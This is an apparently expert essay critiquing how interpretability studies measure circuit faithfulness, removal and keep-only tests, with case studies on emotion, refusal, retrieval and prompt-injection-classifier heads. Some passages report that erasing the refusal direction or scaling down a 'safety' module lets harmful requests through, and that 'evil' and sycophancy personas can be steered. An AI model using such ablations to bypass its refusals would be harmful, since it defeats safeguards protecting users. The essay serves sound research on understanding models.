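The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. The benchmark approximates the curve by measuring f at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, and joining the points with straight lines.

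Mueller and colleagues separate CPR from CMD because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two aims. Some want to find the components that raise performance on a task, while others want to find every component that affects it, including those that lower it. For a concept direction, CPR suits someone looking for the components that increase the projection, and CMD suits someone who wants to reproduce the projection the model computes. The choice makes no difference if the curve never rises above 1, because the two areas then add up to 1.

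Ranking the five components by their scores, with k as the share of components kept, gives a CPR of 0.54 and a CMD of 0.46. If the components did not interact, CPR would be 0.70. Ranking them by the effect of removing each one alone gives a slightly worse CPR of 0.52. The best possible order is A, D, B, C, E, with a CPR of 0.64, and neither ranking finds it. Mueller and colleagues met the same difficulty in real models. On the name task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, ranking connections by the exact effect of patching each one gave a CMD of 0.49, while some fast approximations did better, at 0.01 or 0.02. They suggest that the exact method may have done worse because it used fewer examples, and add that the effects of single connections may poorly predict the effect of changing many at once.

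The areas are relative measures. Mueller and colleagues say that the best and worst values for a real network are hard to anticipate, so they compare each method with random rankings, which got CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75. The upper end of that range follows almost entirely from the chosen sizes. If a ranking recovers nothing until every connection is present, the curve stays at 0 up to the half-way point and then rises in a straight line to 1, which gives an area of 0.749. Small circuits have little effect on the area, because half of the horizontal axis lies between the last two sizes. A method that recovers nothing with 1 per cent of the connections but everything with 2 per cent loses only about 0.014. The left end of the curve is therefore better evidence than the area for a claim that a handful of heads writes a concept.

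### How the ratios mislead

A faithfulness above 1 usually means that the set leaves out components that write against the readout. When Wang and colleagues removed from their circuit the two heads that push against the right name, its logit difference rose to 4.07, against 3.56 for the whole model, which is a faithfulness of 1.14. CPR rewards such an overshoot and CMD penalises it. Faithfulness can also fall below 0, which on the normalised ratio means that the set does worse than no components at all. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a faithfulness of −0.85 for a GPT-2 circuit found and tested on prompts with three names.

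Overshooting also undermines a common method of choosing components, which is to keep the smallest set with a faithfulness near 1. For example, five components might contribute 6, 4, 3, −2 and −1 to a total readout of 10, without interactions. Keeping the top one, two, three, four and five by absolute size gives a faithfulness of 0.6, 1.0, 1.3, 1.1 and 1.0. A researcher using this method would stop at two components. Those two match the total only because the other three contributions, which are not small, cancel out.

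Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, used a rule of this kind to study how four small language models notice mistakes in simple sums. They scored the connections on 5,000 pairs of prompts, then used 1,000 further pairs to find the smallest top-ranked set with a faithfulness between 99 and 101 per cent. The sets had 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1 per cent of the total. The finding is the size of these sets. Their faithfulness on the 1,000 pairs is not independent evidence for them, because they were chosen to score about 100 per cent on those pairs.

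Sets chosen like this can be fragile. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Bertolazzi and colleagues combined the circuits from their eight prompt templates into one circuit for each of two kinds of mistake. These had 245 and 53 connections, and both averaged around 100 per cent. The 49 connections they shared reached only 78.6 and 82.5 per cent, so for the second kind of mistake, dropping four of the 53 connections lowered the score by about 17 points. Other researchers choose the size for readability. Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to get a circuit of 86 units that a person could label by hand, and they report its faithfulness as 0.21, or about a fifth of the behaviour.

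The denominator can also cause trouble, because the gap between the intact model and the baseline can be tiny or even negative on a single prompt. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for circuits that explain the answer to one multiple-choice question at a time. Its readout is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The baseline is the model's readout on a corrupted prompt, which keeps the options but replaces the question with a generic request to choose. Three questions about marketing, put to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gave these results.

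| Question | Intact model | Corrupted prompt | Circuit alone | Normalised faithfulness | Clipped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On the first question the gap is only 0.12, so a modest difference between the circuit and the model produces a score above 2. On the second, the model did better without the question than with it, so the denominator is negative and a circuit that does worse than the intact model scores above 1. Even averaged over all 152 astronomy questions in the test, the score fluctuated widely as the circuits grew.

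The last column holds Wu and Barez's replacement, normalised deviation faithfulness:

NDF = 1 − min(|1 − faithfulness|, 1)

The clipped score treats overshooting and undershooting alike and always lies between 0 and 1, so a few bad prompts can no longer dominate the average. Clipping does not fix the problem with the denominator. The second question still scores 0.68, although it is hard to say what a circuit "recovers" when the baseline exceeds the full readout. Clipping also raises the low end of the scores, so on the multiple-choice tests, random circuits and the complements of the chosen circuits scored around 0.1 to 0.2 instead of 0.

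A simpler remedy is to average before dividing. Suppose one prompt has a gap of 10, of which the set recovers 9, and another has a gap of 0.1, on which the set moves the readout by −0.4. The two ratios are 0.9 and −4, which average −1.55. Dividing the summed effects by the summed gaps gives 8.6 / 10.1, or 0.85. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) recommends averaging first, on the grounds that extreme values on prompts with a small gap are an artefact of the metric and don't indicate a serious defect in the circuit. Marks et al. and Arora et al. also average first. However, prompts with the largest projections then dominate the score, so a set that fails on faint or ambiguous cases of a concept can still score well.

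Even when the ratio is stable, it may be higher for the wrong set of components. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of equal size and counts how often the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on a separate behavioural measure, taken on prompts held out from the search. The paper suggests that a circuit can score well because its computation happens to suit the replacement values, which never occur in the model's normal use.

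*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) replaces the ratio with a check, on each prompt, of whether the circuit picks the same answer as the full model, including on prompts the model gets wrong. The equivalent for a concept direction would be the share of prompts on which the probe gives the same verdict with only the chosen components intact as it does on the full model. This measure has no denominator to distort the score, and it penalizes a set that overshoots on concept-absent prompts. But because the verdict is binary, a set that supplies only part of the projection can still agree with the full model on every prompt.

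## What happens when the top-ranked components are removed?

In most removal tests on concept directions, researchers score the components on one set of prompts, then ablate the highest-scoring ones on another set, starting with one or two and adding more in order of rank. At each step they plot how far the readout falls, alongside the fall from ablating randomly chosen components.

Among tens of thousands of neurons, some will score highly only because of the prompts used to rank them, and their scores will drop on new prompts. Testing the top-ranked components on separate prompts guards against this. Removing components cumulatively may reveal two that can each compensate for the other's removal, provided both rank high. Removing random components gives a baseline for how much the readout falls whichever components are removed.

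For a fair comparison, the random set should match the chosen set in layer and type. If the chosen set is ten heads from the last few layers, the controls should be heads from those layers too. A head in an early layer affects everything after it, and a whole MLP sublayer adds the output of thousands of neurons, so a mixed bag of components would do a different amount of damage for reasons that have nothing to do with the concept. Researchers also need enough random sets to see how much they vary. A simple summary is

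p = (1 + number of random sets that lower the readout at least as much as the chosen set) / (1 + number of random sets)

With 10 random sets, p can't go below 1/11, or about 0.09. With 20 it can reach 0.048.

### Reading a plateau

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, applied most of this procedure to directions for six emotions. They generated 480 short descriptions of everyday events and had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open chat model, respond to each one six times, under instructions such as "Always reply in anger". To get a direction for each emotion at each layer, they averaged the residual stream at the last prompt token for that emotion and subtracted the average over all six emotions.

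Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer by their average attribution score. On 480 new descriptions, they set the top 2 neurons in every layer to zero at the last token, then the top 4, and so on up to 128. They measured the projection onto the emotion's direction, summed over all 28 layers. This sum fell steeply until they had removed 4 neurons per layer, then levelled off. Removing random neurons from the same layers, averaged over 10 draws, barely changed it. They concluded that only a few neurons dominate emotional expression.

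Part of this result follows from the ranking itself. In any ablation measured on the projection, some of the fall is the removed neurons' own attribution scores, and the rest comes from changes in later components. This experiment doesn't separate the two. Because the neurons with the largest scores are removed first, the scores alone produce a curve that starts steep and then flattens for any direction. Random neurons push both with and against the direction and mostly cancel out, so their curve stays near zero.

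Summing the reading over layers enlarges the neurons' direct contribution to the fall. A neuron's output stays in the residual stream, so removing it lowers the reading at its own layer and at later layers with a similar direction. In the deeper layers of this model, the directions for one emotion were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities typically above 0.9. If a neuron in the seventh layer from the end writes 1 along the direction, removing it can lower the total by almost 7 even if no other component changes its output. The test could still have failed if the scores had not carried over to new descriptions, or if later components had made up the loss.

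The plateau is harder to interpret. A curve can flatten because the readout has reached its level with everything ablated. It can also flatten far above that level, because the rest of the signal comes from many components with small scores or because other components have compensated for the removed ones. Suppose the readout is 100 in the intact model and 20 with everything ablated. If the curve levels off at 25, completeness is 5/80, or about 0.06, and the removed components account for nearly all of the signal. If it levels off at 70, completeness is 50/80, or about 0.63, and most of the signal comes from other components. The two curves can have the same shape. Wang and colleagues report how much the projection changed but not the level it would reach with everything ablated, so their plateau doesn't distinguish these cases.

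The spacing of the horizontal axis can also create the impression of a plateau. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a larger open model, and went up to 512 neurons per layer. These are the falls in the projection for anger:

| Neurons removed per layer | Top-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 297 | 0.8 |
| 32 | 498 | 3.1 |
| 128 | 657 | 9.8 |
| 512 | 837 | 41.7 |

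Wang and colleagues describe this as the same pattern as in Llama, but each time the number of neurons removed quadruples, the projection falls by another 160 to 200, with no sign of levelling off. The curve would look flat on an evenly spaced axis, where the step from 2 to 8 neurons takes up about 1 per cent of the width and the step from 128 to 512 three quarters. Across the six emotions, removing the top 2 neurons per layer produced between 10 and 24 per cent of the fall that removing 512 produced. Removing the neurons ranked 257th to 512th lowered the anger projection by a further 87, while going from 256 to 512 random neurons lowered it by 21. The scores are very concentrated, since the first neurons each have a far larger effect than later ones, but a handful of neurons per layer doesn't account for the direction in this model.

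The experiment also does not show whether the model would have sounded less angry, because Wang and colleagues measured the ablations' effect only on the projection, not on generated text. They did test the directions on text by adding them to the residual stream with the emotional instruction removed. In Llama this produced the intended emotion 91 per cent of the time. In Qwen the rate was about 93 per cent each for happiness and surprise but below 5 per cent for anger, sadness, fear and disgust, which they attribute to safety training. A large fall in Qwen's anger projection is therefore weak evidence that its replies would be less angry, because raising that projection hardly ever produced an angry reply.

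### When random heads matter too

Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on attention heads. They ranked the heads by zeroing them one at a time and measuring the projection directly after each head's own attention sublayer. At that point, the effect of zeroing a head is just its raw attribution score, so the ranking is equivalent to ranking by attribution, even though it uses an intervention. In Llama, removing up to 8 heads per layer gave the familiar steep fall and plateau, while removing random heads had little effect.

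In Qwen the random heads were not so harmless. These are the falls in the projection, with the range over the six emotions:

| Heads removed per layer | Top-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 to 153 | 129 |
| 2 | 151 to 225 | 171 |
| 4 | 241 to 355 | 210 |
| 8 | 434 to 562 | 323 |

When one head was removed per layer, removing a random head lowered the projection more than removing the top-ranked head for every emotion except surprise. When eight were removed, the top-ranked heads had the larger effect, but removing random heads still lowered the projection by 57 to 74 per cent as much. Removing a ninth head per layer made the fall smaller for all six emotions, so either the ninth heads wrote against the emotions or the later layers responded differently. Wang and colleagues present the head results as evidence that the selected heads are causally important. There is a difference between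 the selected and random heads, but it is much smaller than the total fall suggests, and it only becomes clear once several heads per layer are removed.

Zeroing a random head in every layer probably has a large effect because it removes each head's average output as well as information about emotion. Heads add this average output on nearly every prompt, and later layers were trained with it in place. Zeroing random neurons does less damage because each one contributes so little. The effect of a random control can therefore be negligible for one type of component and substantial for another, even in the same model and on the same prompts.

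Son and colleagues made a similar comparison for refusal. They separated safety refusals from knowledge refusals, where the question is about something that doesn't exist or that the model can't know. They built 213 matched sets of four prompts, each containing one prompt for each kind of refusal and an answerable near-copy of each. The directions for the two kinds of refusal shared a large part, but each also had a part of its own. To find the heads behind the part specific to knowledge refusals, they scored every head by how much more it wrote along that part on refused prompts than on the answerable copies.

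They then ablated the ten highest-scoring heads in three models that they had fine-tuned to give both kinds of refusal. In all three, this lowered the projection onto the knowledge-specific part substantially more than ablating random heads did. They also ablated the five heads with the highest scores on the shared part of the direction, which again lowered the projection more than ablating random heads did, over 20 random samples.

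As in the emotion tests, Son and colleagues measured the projection. They didn't count how many refusals disappeared when they ablated the heads, and they caution that the result concerns the projection and isn't a complete account of the circuit. The position of the heads also affects how informative the result is. In the Llama and Qwen models, the top heads for the shared direction are in the last fifth of the layers. If the projection is measured near the end of the model, very few components can respond to the loss of these heads, and the drop mostly reflects the removal of what the heads themselves wrote. In the Gemma model, the top heads are spread from about 12 to 60 per cent of the way through, so later components have more chance to respond and the drop is more informative.

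For the knowledge-specific heads, even the layer of measurement is uncertain. In the main text, Son and colleagues select heads by their contribution to the direction at the final layer. In an appendix, they say the target is the direction from the layer where the two kinds of refusal agree most, a quarter to half of the way through the model. Heads in later layers can't affect the residual stream there, so the two descriptions imply different tests.

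Ablating the heads with high scores on the shared direction is a more demanding control than ablating random heads. It changed the knowledge-specific projection less, and less consistently, than ablating the knowledge-specific heads did, and it sometimes raised the projection slightly. Random heads may have small outputs, so a larger effect than theirs could mean only that the chosen heads have large outputs. The shared-direction heads are also prominent in refusal, so this control shows that the effect depends on which direction a head writes along. In the Gemma model, however, removing the knowledge-specific heads raised the projection on safety prompts.

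### Erasing the direction from a set of components

Siu and colleagues measured behaviour. They left each component running but removed the part of its output that lies along the refusal direction. They first did this to all the components that come before the point where they had found the direction, then stopped intervening on them one by one, as long as the effect on refusal stayed nearly the same. They searched on one set of prompts and tested the result on 512 others, using a separate model to judge whether the answers were harmful.

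The table compares the effects of erasing the direction from the chosen components and from the remaining ones. Each figure is a percentage of the effect of erasing the direction from the residual stream.

| Model | Components in the set | Erased from the set | Erased from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 27 | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 11 of 29 | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 | 90.9% | 34.6% |
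| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 | 100.5% | 17.8% |

The experiment is a joint removal test, although Siu and colleagues call these sets sufficient. Refusal breaks down when the set's writing along the direction is removed, so that writing is jointly necessary. The last column comes closer to a usual sufficiency test, because the direction is erased from all the other components and the chosen set is its only remaining source. Refusal survived almost intact in Gemma and Phi. In Qwen, about a third of the full effect appeared, so the components outside the set contribute something that the model uses. Even in Gemma and Phi, the set did not produce refusals alone, because the other components still supplied everything that does not lie along the direction.

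The remaining components also serve as the control. They outnumber the chosen ones, so set size can't explain why the chosen set has a larger effect. But the search discarded them because they mattered least, so some difference is almost inevitable. The chosen components come mostly from the later half of the layers involved. Random sets matched for size, component type and layer would show how unusual the chosen set is.

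The search also shows why testing components one at a time can fail. At the start, the intervention covered every component that had passed a first screening, and leaving out any single one made almost no difference in any of the four models. Individual components mattered only after the search had discarded many others.

The final set is also not unique. In more than half of the steps, two or more components were practically tied to be dropped next, and the order of their names decided which went first. When Siu and colleagues broke the ties at random, the resulting sets shared a core of 8 to 12 components, and another 3 to 9 appeared only in some runs. The effect on the test prompts differed by at most 2.8 percentage points between runs. The data therefore support a claim about the core much better than a claim about any one component outside it.

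Siu and colleagues also varied the two cut-offs that control the search. With the most permissive first cut-off, their table shows the measured effect dropping by 13 points in Mistral, 18 in Phi and 20 in Qwen, although they write that the results stayed within about five points of the original in every setting. The searches at that cut-off ended with only 7 to 9 components, so the sets can become too small, though they are stable over a moderate range of settings.

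The attribution scores would not have predicted these results well. The chosen sets account for only 50 to 63 per cent of the refusal direction, yet erasing the direction from them had nearly the full effect. One possible reason is that refusal has a threshold, and removing 55 per cent of the projection may bring the projection below it when removing 45 per cent does not.

Another possible reason is that the scores measure differences between the two sets of prompts. Leaving out either of the two MLPs with negative shares in Qwen3-4B weakened the intervention by about 10 points. Siu and colleagues found that MLPs generally write toward refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts. Such an MLP can have a large positive projection on both but a negative difference, because the projection is slightly smaller on harmful prompts. If refusal depends on the total projection, removing a constant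 contribution, like that of Head A in the film-review example, can matter as much as removing one that differs between the prompts.

Refusals could also drop because the model had stopped working properly, so Siu and colleagues ran general tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Erasing the direction from every earlier component in Phi-4-Mini lowered its arithmetic score by 28 points, while the restricted version, which also left out some of the stream's dimensions, lowered it by 1.4. For Phi at least, the restricted intervention affects refusal without the broad damage of the full one.

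### A collapse and a slight decline

Removing high-scoring components can have anywhere from a total to a barely noticeable effect on a model's behavior. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* reports one of the largest effects, for heads that find information in long texts. The test hides a sentence in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and asks a question that requires understanding the sentence, not copying it. For instance, a head may attend to the words "Eiffel Tower" in the hidden sentence and write in the direction of "Yuki", the name that answers the question.

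The paper's method, LOCOS, scores a head by projecting its output onto the direction for the correct next word. It counts what the head writes from reading the hidden sentence, minus what it writes on average from reading a stretch of the same length elsewhere. The direction represents a word in the model's vocabulary, so it changes with every answer, unlike the direction for a probed concept. To ablate a head, the team replaced the vector that determines where it attends with that head's average vector from 50 sample trials, then tested the effect on 800 further trials.

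In Qwen3-8B, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.401 before ablation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating the top 5 LOCOS heads lowered it to 0.321, and ablating the top 50 lowered it to 0.000. Ablating 50 heads chosen by an earlier method, which selects heads that attend to the word the model is about to produce, lowered it to 0.292. Ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in the sixth.

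A model that produces nonsense could also score zero, so the team gave the ablated models questions they could answer without a text, on capital cities, well-known facts and simple sums. Scores on these questions stayed near normal. In Qwen3-8B, the same ablation cut accuracy on two other tests with long documents from 0.55 to 0.08 and from 0.62 to 0.20, while ablating random heads changed accuracy by at most 0.05. Results on the long-document tests were less consistent in the other model families.

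Another control tests whether removing any heads that write toward the answer would lower the answer's score. The team ablated the heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, and the results were about the same as for random heads. They argue that these heads also write strongly toward the answer, but from other parts of the text, so losing that writing can't by itself explain the damage from removing the top-ranked heads. This is reasonable evidence, but a head can also get a negative score by writing against the answer when it reads the hidden sentence, and removing such a head should help the model. The control is only partly matched, because the top-ranked and most negative heads may have scores of similar size but contribute different amounts of support for the answer.

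Ranking heads by what they write, as LOCOS does, does not always work better than ranking them only by where they attend. On Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads left the score at 0.000 with the LOCOS ranking and 0.148 with the attention-only ranking. The order reversed on Gemma-3-27B, where ablating the top 20 heads left the score at 0.369 with LOCOS and 0.118 with the attention-only ranking.

Even a total collapse is weak evidence about individual heads. When the team ranked heads by activation patching instead, only 2 of the top 10 in Qwen3-8B and 3 of the top 10 in Gemma-3-12B were also on the LOCOS lists. The team therefore treats the top heads as a group that performs retrieval together, and doesn't claim that the model depends on each one.

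Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) found a much weaker effect with a related score. They studied a 12-layer classifier that detects prompt injection, which is text written to trick a language model into following an attacker's instructions. Their score multiplies a head's projection onto the direction separating "attack" from "harmless" by two measures of how much the head and its layer contribute to the residual stream. They evaluated the classifier on 30,000 prompts, a third of them attacks.

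Removing the six heads that mattered most for correctly detected attacks lowered the classifier's F1 score by 0.014, from about 0.912 to 0.898. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are right. The classifier missed 257 more attacks out of roughly 10,000 and correctly passed 50 more harmless prompts. Removing six heads chosen by projection alone lowered F1 by 0.009, and removing six chosen by contribution alone lowered it by 0.007.

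For harmless verdicts, projection alone identified the important heads better than the combined score did. Removing the heads it ranked highest lowered F1 by 0.015, compared with 0.009 for the combined score. Although the heads chosen by projection were credited with harmless verdicts, removing them made the classifier catch 273 fewer attacks and correctly pass 47 more harmless prompts. This may be partly because the rankings for the two groups overlap, with the same two last-layer heads near the top of both.

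Removing six heads rather than fifty doesn't explain the whole difference, since removing just the first five LOCOS heads lowered Qwen3-8B's retrieval score by a fifth. Bouger and colleagues suggest that other parts of the classifier compensate, or that it has spare capacity. Later components are unlikely to compensate for the heads in the last layer, because only one MLP and the final classification step come after them. More plausibly, other heads were already supplying the same evidence.

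F1 also depends only on the classifier's final decisions, so removing the heads could weaken the evidence for thousands of confident decisions without changing any of them. The difference between the classifier's two output scores would show this weakening. Bouger and colleagues call the effect moderate and take it as confirmation that the heads have a causal role. But their table doesn't include a comparison with random heads, so the fall of 0.014 might be no larger than the loss from removing any six heads in the same layers.

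## What happens when only the top-ranked components are kept?

A keep-only test leaves the chosen components running but switches off almost everything that feeds them. Suppose a head in layer 16 writes along the direction for French. It has to attend to the right words and detect that they are French, using information from earlier heads and MLPs. If researchers replace all the earlier outputs with averages, the residual stream that reaches layer 16 contains only the word embeddings plus a constant. The head now has to work from that input, although its high attribution score was measured with the whole model running.

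### Why small sets collapse

Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, ran both tests on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 1,600 attention heads. The model read hospital discharge summaries and assigned diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. It wrote each code one character at a time, so each choice was a single token. The readout was the margin by which the model preferred the token it wrote to the alternatives. For each summary, Saha Roy ranked the heads by how much they supported that margin, then replaced either the top heads or all the others with their averages.

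| Heads in the set | Share of the margin lost when they are removed | Share left when only they are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | about −0.6 |
| 8 | 0.62 | about −0.6 |
| 16 | 0.88 | about −0.6 |
| 40 | 1.22 | about −0.6 |
| 100 | 1.42 | about −0.6 |

A loss above 1 or a negative share in the last column means that the model now scores a different token higher. At every size, the heads look necessary but not sufficient. The keep-only test was mild, because it replaced the other heads only at the token where the model makes its choice and left the MLPs and the processing of all earlier tokens unchanged.

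Saha Roy's explanation is that averaging out some 1,500 heads removes the base of the residual stream, which the chosen heads depend on. The paper concludes that isolating heads this way doesn't test sufficiency, because the question was never whether they work without the rest of the model. However, the last column does matter if the claim is that eight heads explain the decision and the rest of the model can be left out of the account. It doesn't matter if the claim is that they carry the decision inside a working model. The flat scores in that column are also hard to interpret without the score of an empty set. If the margin is −0.6 with every head replaced, the normalised faithfulness of these sets is 0, and the sets tested are too small for anything to start working.

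Saha Roy instead used patching, inserting the chosen heads' saved outputs from the original run into a run on another patient's summary, at a point where the model had written a different token. For the first letter of a code, 8 heads restored 0.67 of the original preference, 40 restored 0.86 and 100 restored 0.96, while random sets never restored more than 0.09. The saved outputs already include the effects of everything upstream, so these figures support only the narrower claim that the heads' outputs can largely restore the preference once the upstream components have run normally.

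*Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of how a protein model predicts the start of a protein, uses the strict design, setting every component to zero except a chosen subset and checking whether that subset reproduces the behaviour. The subset grows in stages, from attention in two layers, to the same attention plus MLPs, to a full minimal circuit. A jump in the score between stages points to what the smaller subset was missing.

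### Supplying the early layers

Most researchers avoid the collapse by leaving the first layers switched on in every run. Marks and colleagues kept on the embedding and first two layers of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) kept on the embedding and layer 0 in Pythia-70M, and layers 0 to 2 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B.

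Both studies use features instead of heads or neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Hanna and Mueller found that many early features detect a single word. If the word occurs in only one test sentence, its detector has a small average effect and falls below the cut-off for the circuit. Later layers then get no information that the word was there.

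That is a fair reason, but the result then shows only that the chosen components are sufficient together with everything in the first few layers. The reported circuit size leaves those layers out, and in Pythia each dictionary has 32,768 features.

This can matter a lot. In the five-component example, B and C write only if D is intact, and D has a low score. Suppose D is in the first layer and researchers leave it on in every run, including the run with the empty set. The readout is then 1 for the empty set and 10 for the full model.

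| Set kept | Faithfulness with nothing supplied | Faithfulness with D supplied |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| A, B | 0.4 | 0.78 |
| A, B, C | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The three highest-scoring components look like a complete explanation when D is supplied, but they recover less than half of the readout without it. The two columns measure different things, and both are correct.

The baseline has to include the supplied layers, or the set gets credit for their effect. Suppose the readout is 0 with everything ablated, 4 with only the early layers on, 8 with the early layers and the chosen set on, and 10 in the full model. The set scores 8/10, or 0.8, when measured from 0, but (8 − 4)/(10 − 4), or 0.67, when measured from 4. The difference may be large for a concept direction because single words can reveal much of a concept, as when the embeddings of a French prompt already show that its words are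 French.

### Faithfulness of 0.07, 0.20 and 3.48

Hanna and Mueller studied sentence openings that can be read in two ways. "The guitarist knew the song" can end there or continue with "was too long". "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which means that he signed the bill, or with "was", which makes the bill the subject of a new clause. They kept the features with the largest effects in either direction, set the others to zero, and measured faithfulness using the difference between the logits of the two continuations.

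| Model | Sentence type | Features kept | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | "The guitarist knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-70M | "After the politician signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "The guitarist knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "After the politician signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |

A value of 0.20 means the kept features recover a fifth of the behaviour, and a value of 0.07 means they recover almost none of it. Hanna and Mueller expected a low value for Gemma because a larger model should spread the same behaviour over more features.

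The score of 3.48 means that the kept features move the readout about three and a half times as far from the baseline as the whole model does, so it is not a better result than the 0.20. Hanna and Mueller think the circuit lacks many features that push toward the other reading. When they lowered the cut-off, the score moved toward 1, though not steadily. Averaging may also contribute to the high value, because the score is the mean of only 24 ratios, and one sentence with a tiny denominator could raise it a lot.

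Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and thousands in Gemma, too many to label by hand. Hanna and Mueller therefore draw conclusions only from the most influential features and don't claim to have found the full mechanism.

### Two hundred neurons

On the easier task of choosing a singular or plural verb, Marks and colleagues recovered most of Pythia's behaviour with fewer than 100 units, while recovering half of it took about 1,500 neurons. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the autoencoder features. An autoencoder never reproduces an activation exactly, and the study counts the leftover vector as a single unit, although it can hold any amount of information. When Marks and colleagues removed the leftover vectors from the residual stream, the circuits could no longer come near the full model's performance.

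Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons, rather than 1,500, for near-perfect faithfulness on the same task in Llama 3.1 8B, largely because the two studies counted different things as neurons. Earlier work used the entries of the vector that an MLP adds to the stream, while Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP, before its output matrix mixes them. That change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Most of the remaining gap between neurons and features closed when they replaced the usual estimate of each neuron's effect with *RelP*, which needs one backward pass through the model instead of ten. They chose the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others, so the result isn't an artefact of selection.

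Completeness near 0 shows that the neurons outside the chosen set hold no working copy of the computation, which faithfulness can't show. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, and ablating the chosen 200 while all the others run lowers the readout to about its level with every neuron ablated.

Still, this test is easier to pass than the one that Saha Roy's heads failed. It ablates only MLP neurons, so all the attention heads keep running, including those that carry the subject's number to the place where the model picks the verb. The ablated neurons are also set to their average activation over sentences of the same template, which preserves what those sentences have in common. The result supports the narrower claim that, given working attention, 200 neurons do what the MLPs need to do for this task. When Arora and colleagues also cut connections between neurons, starting from the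 top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness.

### Scaling a module and steering at a head

Papers on concept directions usually run a different test from keeping only the top-ranked components. Su and colleagues, for example, group the few heads with the highest cosine scores into a "module" and multiply their outputs by a single number. On 3,188 French questions, multiplying the outputs of the five "French" heads in Gemma-2-2B's chat version by −1 cut the share of French replies from 85.35 per cent to 1.66 per cent. Subtracting a French feature directly cut it to 3.98 per cent at best. They also report that scaling down a "safety" module raised the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench test by 72.7 per cent, and that scaling up a "reasoning" module improved scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 1.6 per cent.

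The French result is strong evidence that these heads can switch the language of a reply. But multiplying their output by −1 does not test removal, because it subtracts that output twice. If a module supplies 4 of a total projection of 10, zeroing it leaves 6 and flipping it leaves 2, so flipping can cross a threshold that removal would not. Flipping can also cause errors outside the concept. With the "San Francisco" module flipped, the model listed New York City, London and Chicago among five cities in California.

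Su and colleagues tried amplification factors from 10 to 10,000 and settled on 10,000, which leaves the other heads in the same layer with almost no weight after normalisation. The replies then tended to mention the concept repeatedly. Like any amplification test, this shows that the module's output is related to the concept, but not how much of the normal signal comes from it. The gain on maths problems is better behavioural evidence, but it is small, and Su and colleagues computed the reasoning vector from 100 of the benchmark's own test questions (without the answers).

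The ranking is also open to doubt. Saha Roy first scored heads by their cosine with a fixed direction, the average embedding of the correct codes, but abandoned this method because each head had its own stable alignment with any fixed direction, whatever the text. A test for heads with unusually high cosines found some in all 800 trials in which there was nothing to find. The two heads that came up most reliably ranked 128th and 364th of 1,600 by their effect on the choice of a code's first letter. But Su and colleagues' five French heads stood out clearly from the rest and changed the replies, so the objection is stronger for concepts where nobody has measured a change in behaviour.

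Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked for the attention heads behind six persona traits, including "evil", "sycophancy" and "humorous". They took a difference of means for each trait and compared it across layers. Its direction changed abruptly at the attention sublayer of layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and of layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. They then scored each head in that layer by the dot product of its difference of means with the sublayer's. Three heads stood out in each model for every trait. Adding a multiple of these heads' own trait vectors to their outputs strengthened the trait in the replies, as judged by another model, and degraded the text less than adding the usual vector to the residual stream.

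That is a useful method of control, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that three heads "independently govern" persona. Adding a fixed vector to a head's output has the same effect on everything downstream as adding the corresponding vector to the stream just after that sublayer. The head's own computation plays no part in the result, and adding the same vector at a neighbouring head's output (after each head's matrix) would have the same effect. The experiment shows that the vector recorded from these heads brings out the trait when added at that layer. A removal test and a keep-only test are needed to find out whether the heads produce enough of it in a normal run and whether other heads could replace them.

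Izawa and colleagues steered at each sublayer with the same coefficient, 2.5, but applied it to that sublayer's own difference-of-means vector. Sublayers with longer vectors therefore got a larger push, so part of their advantage may come from vector length.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a paper on varieties of sycophancy, uses the word "sufficiency" for a test of this kind. The test injects a few directions into a neutral run and measures the fraction of the full behavioural shift that they recover. With eight directions at layer 18, recovery was clean for strategic flattery, weaker for friendly agreement and unreliable for conflict avoidance.

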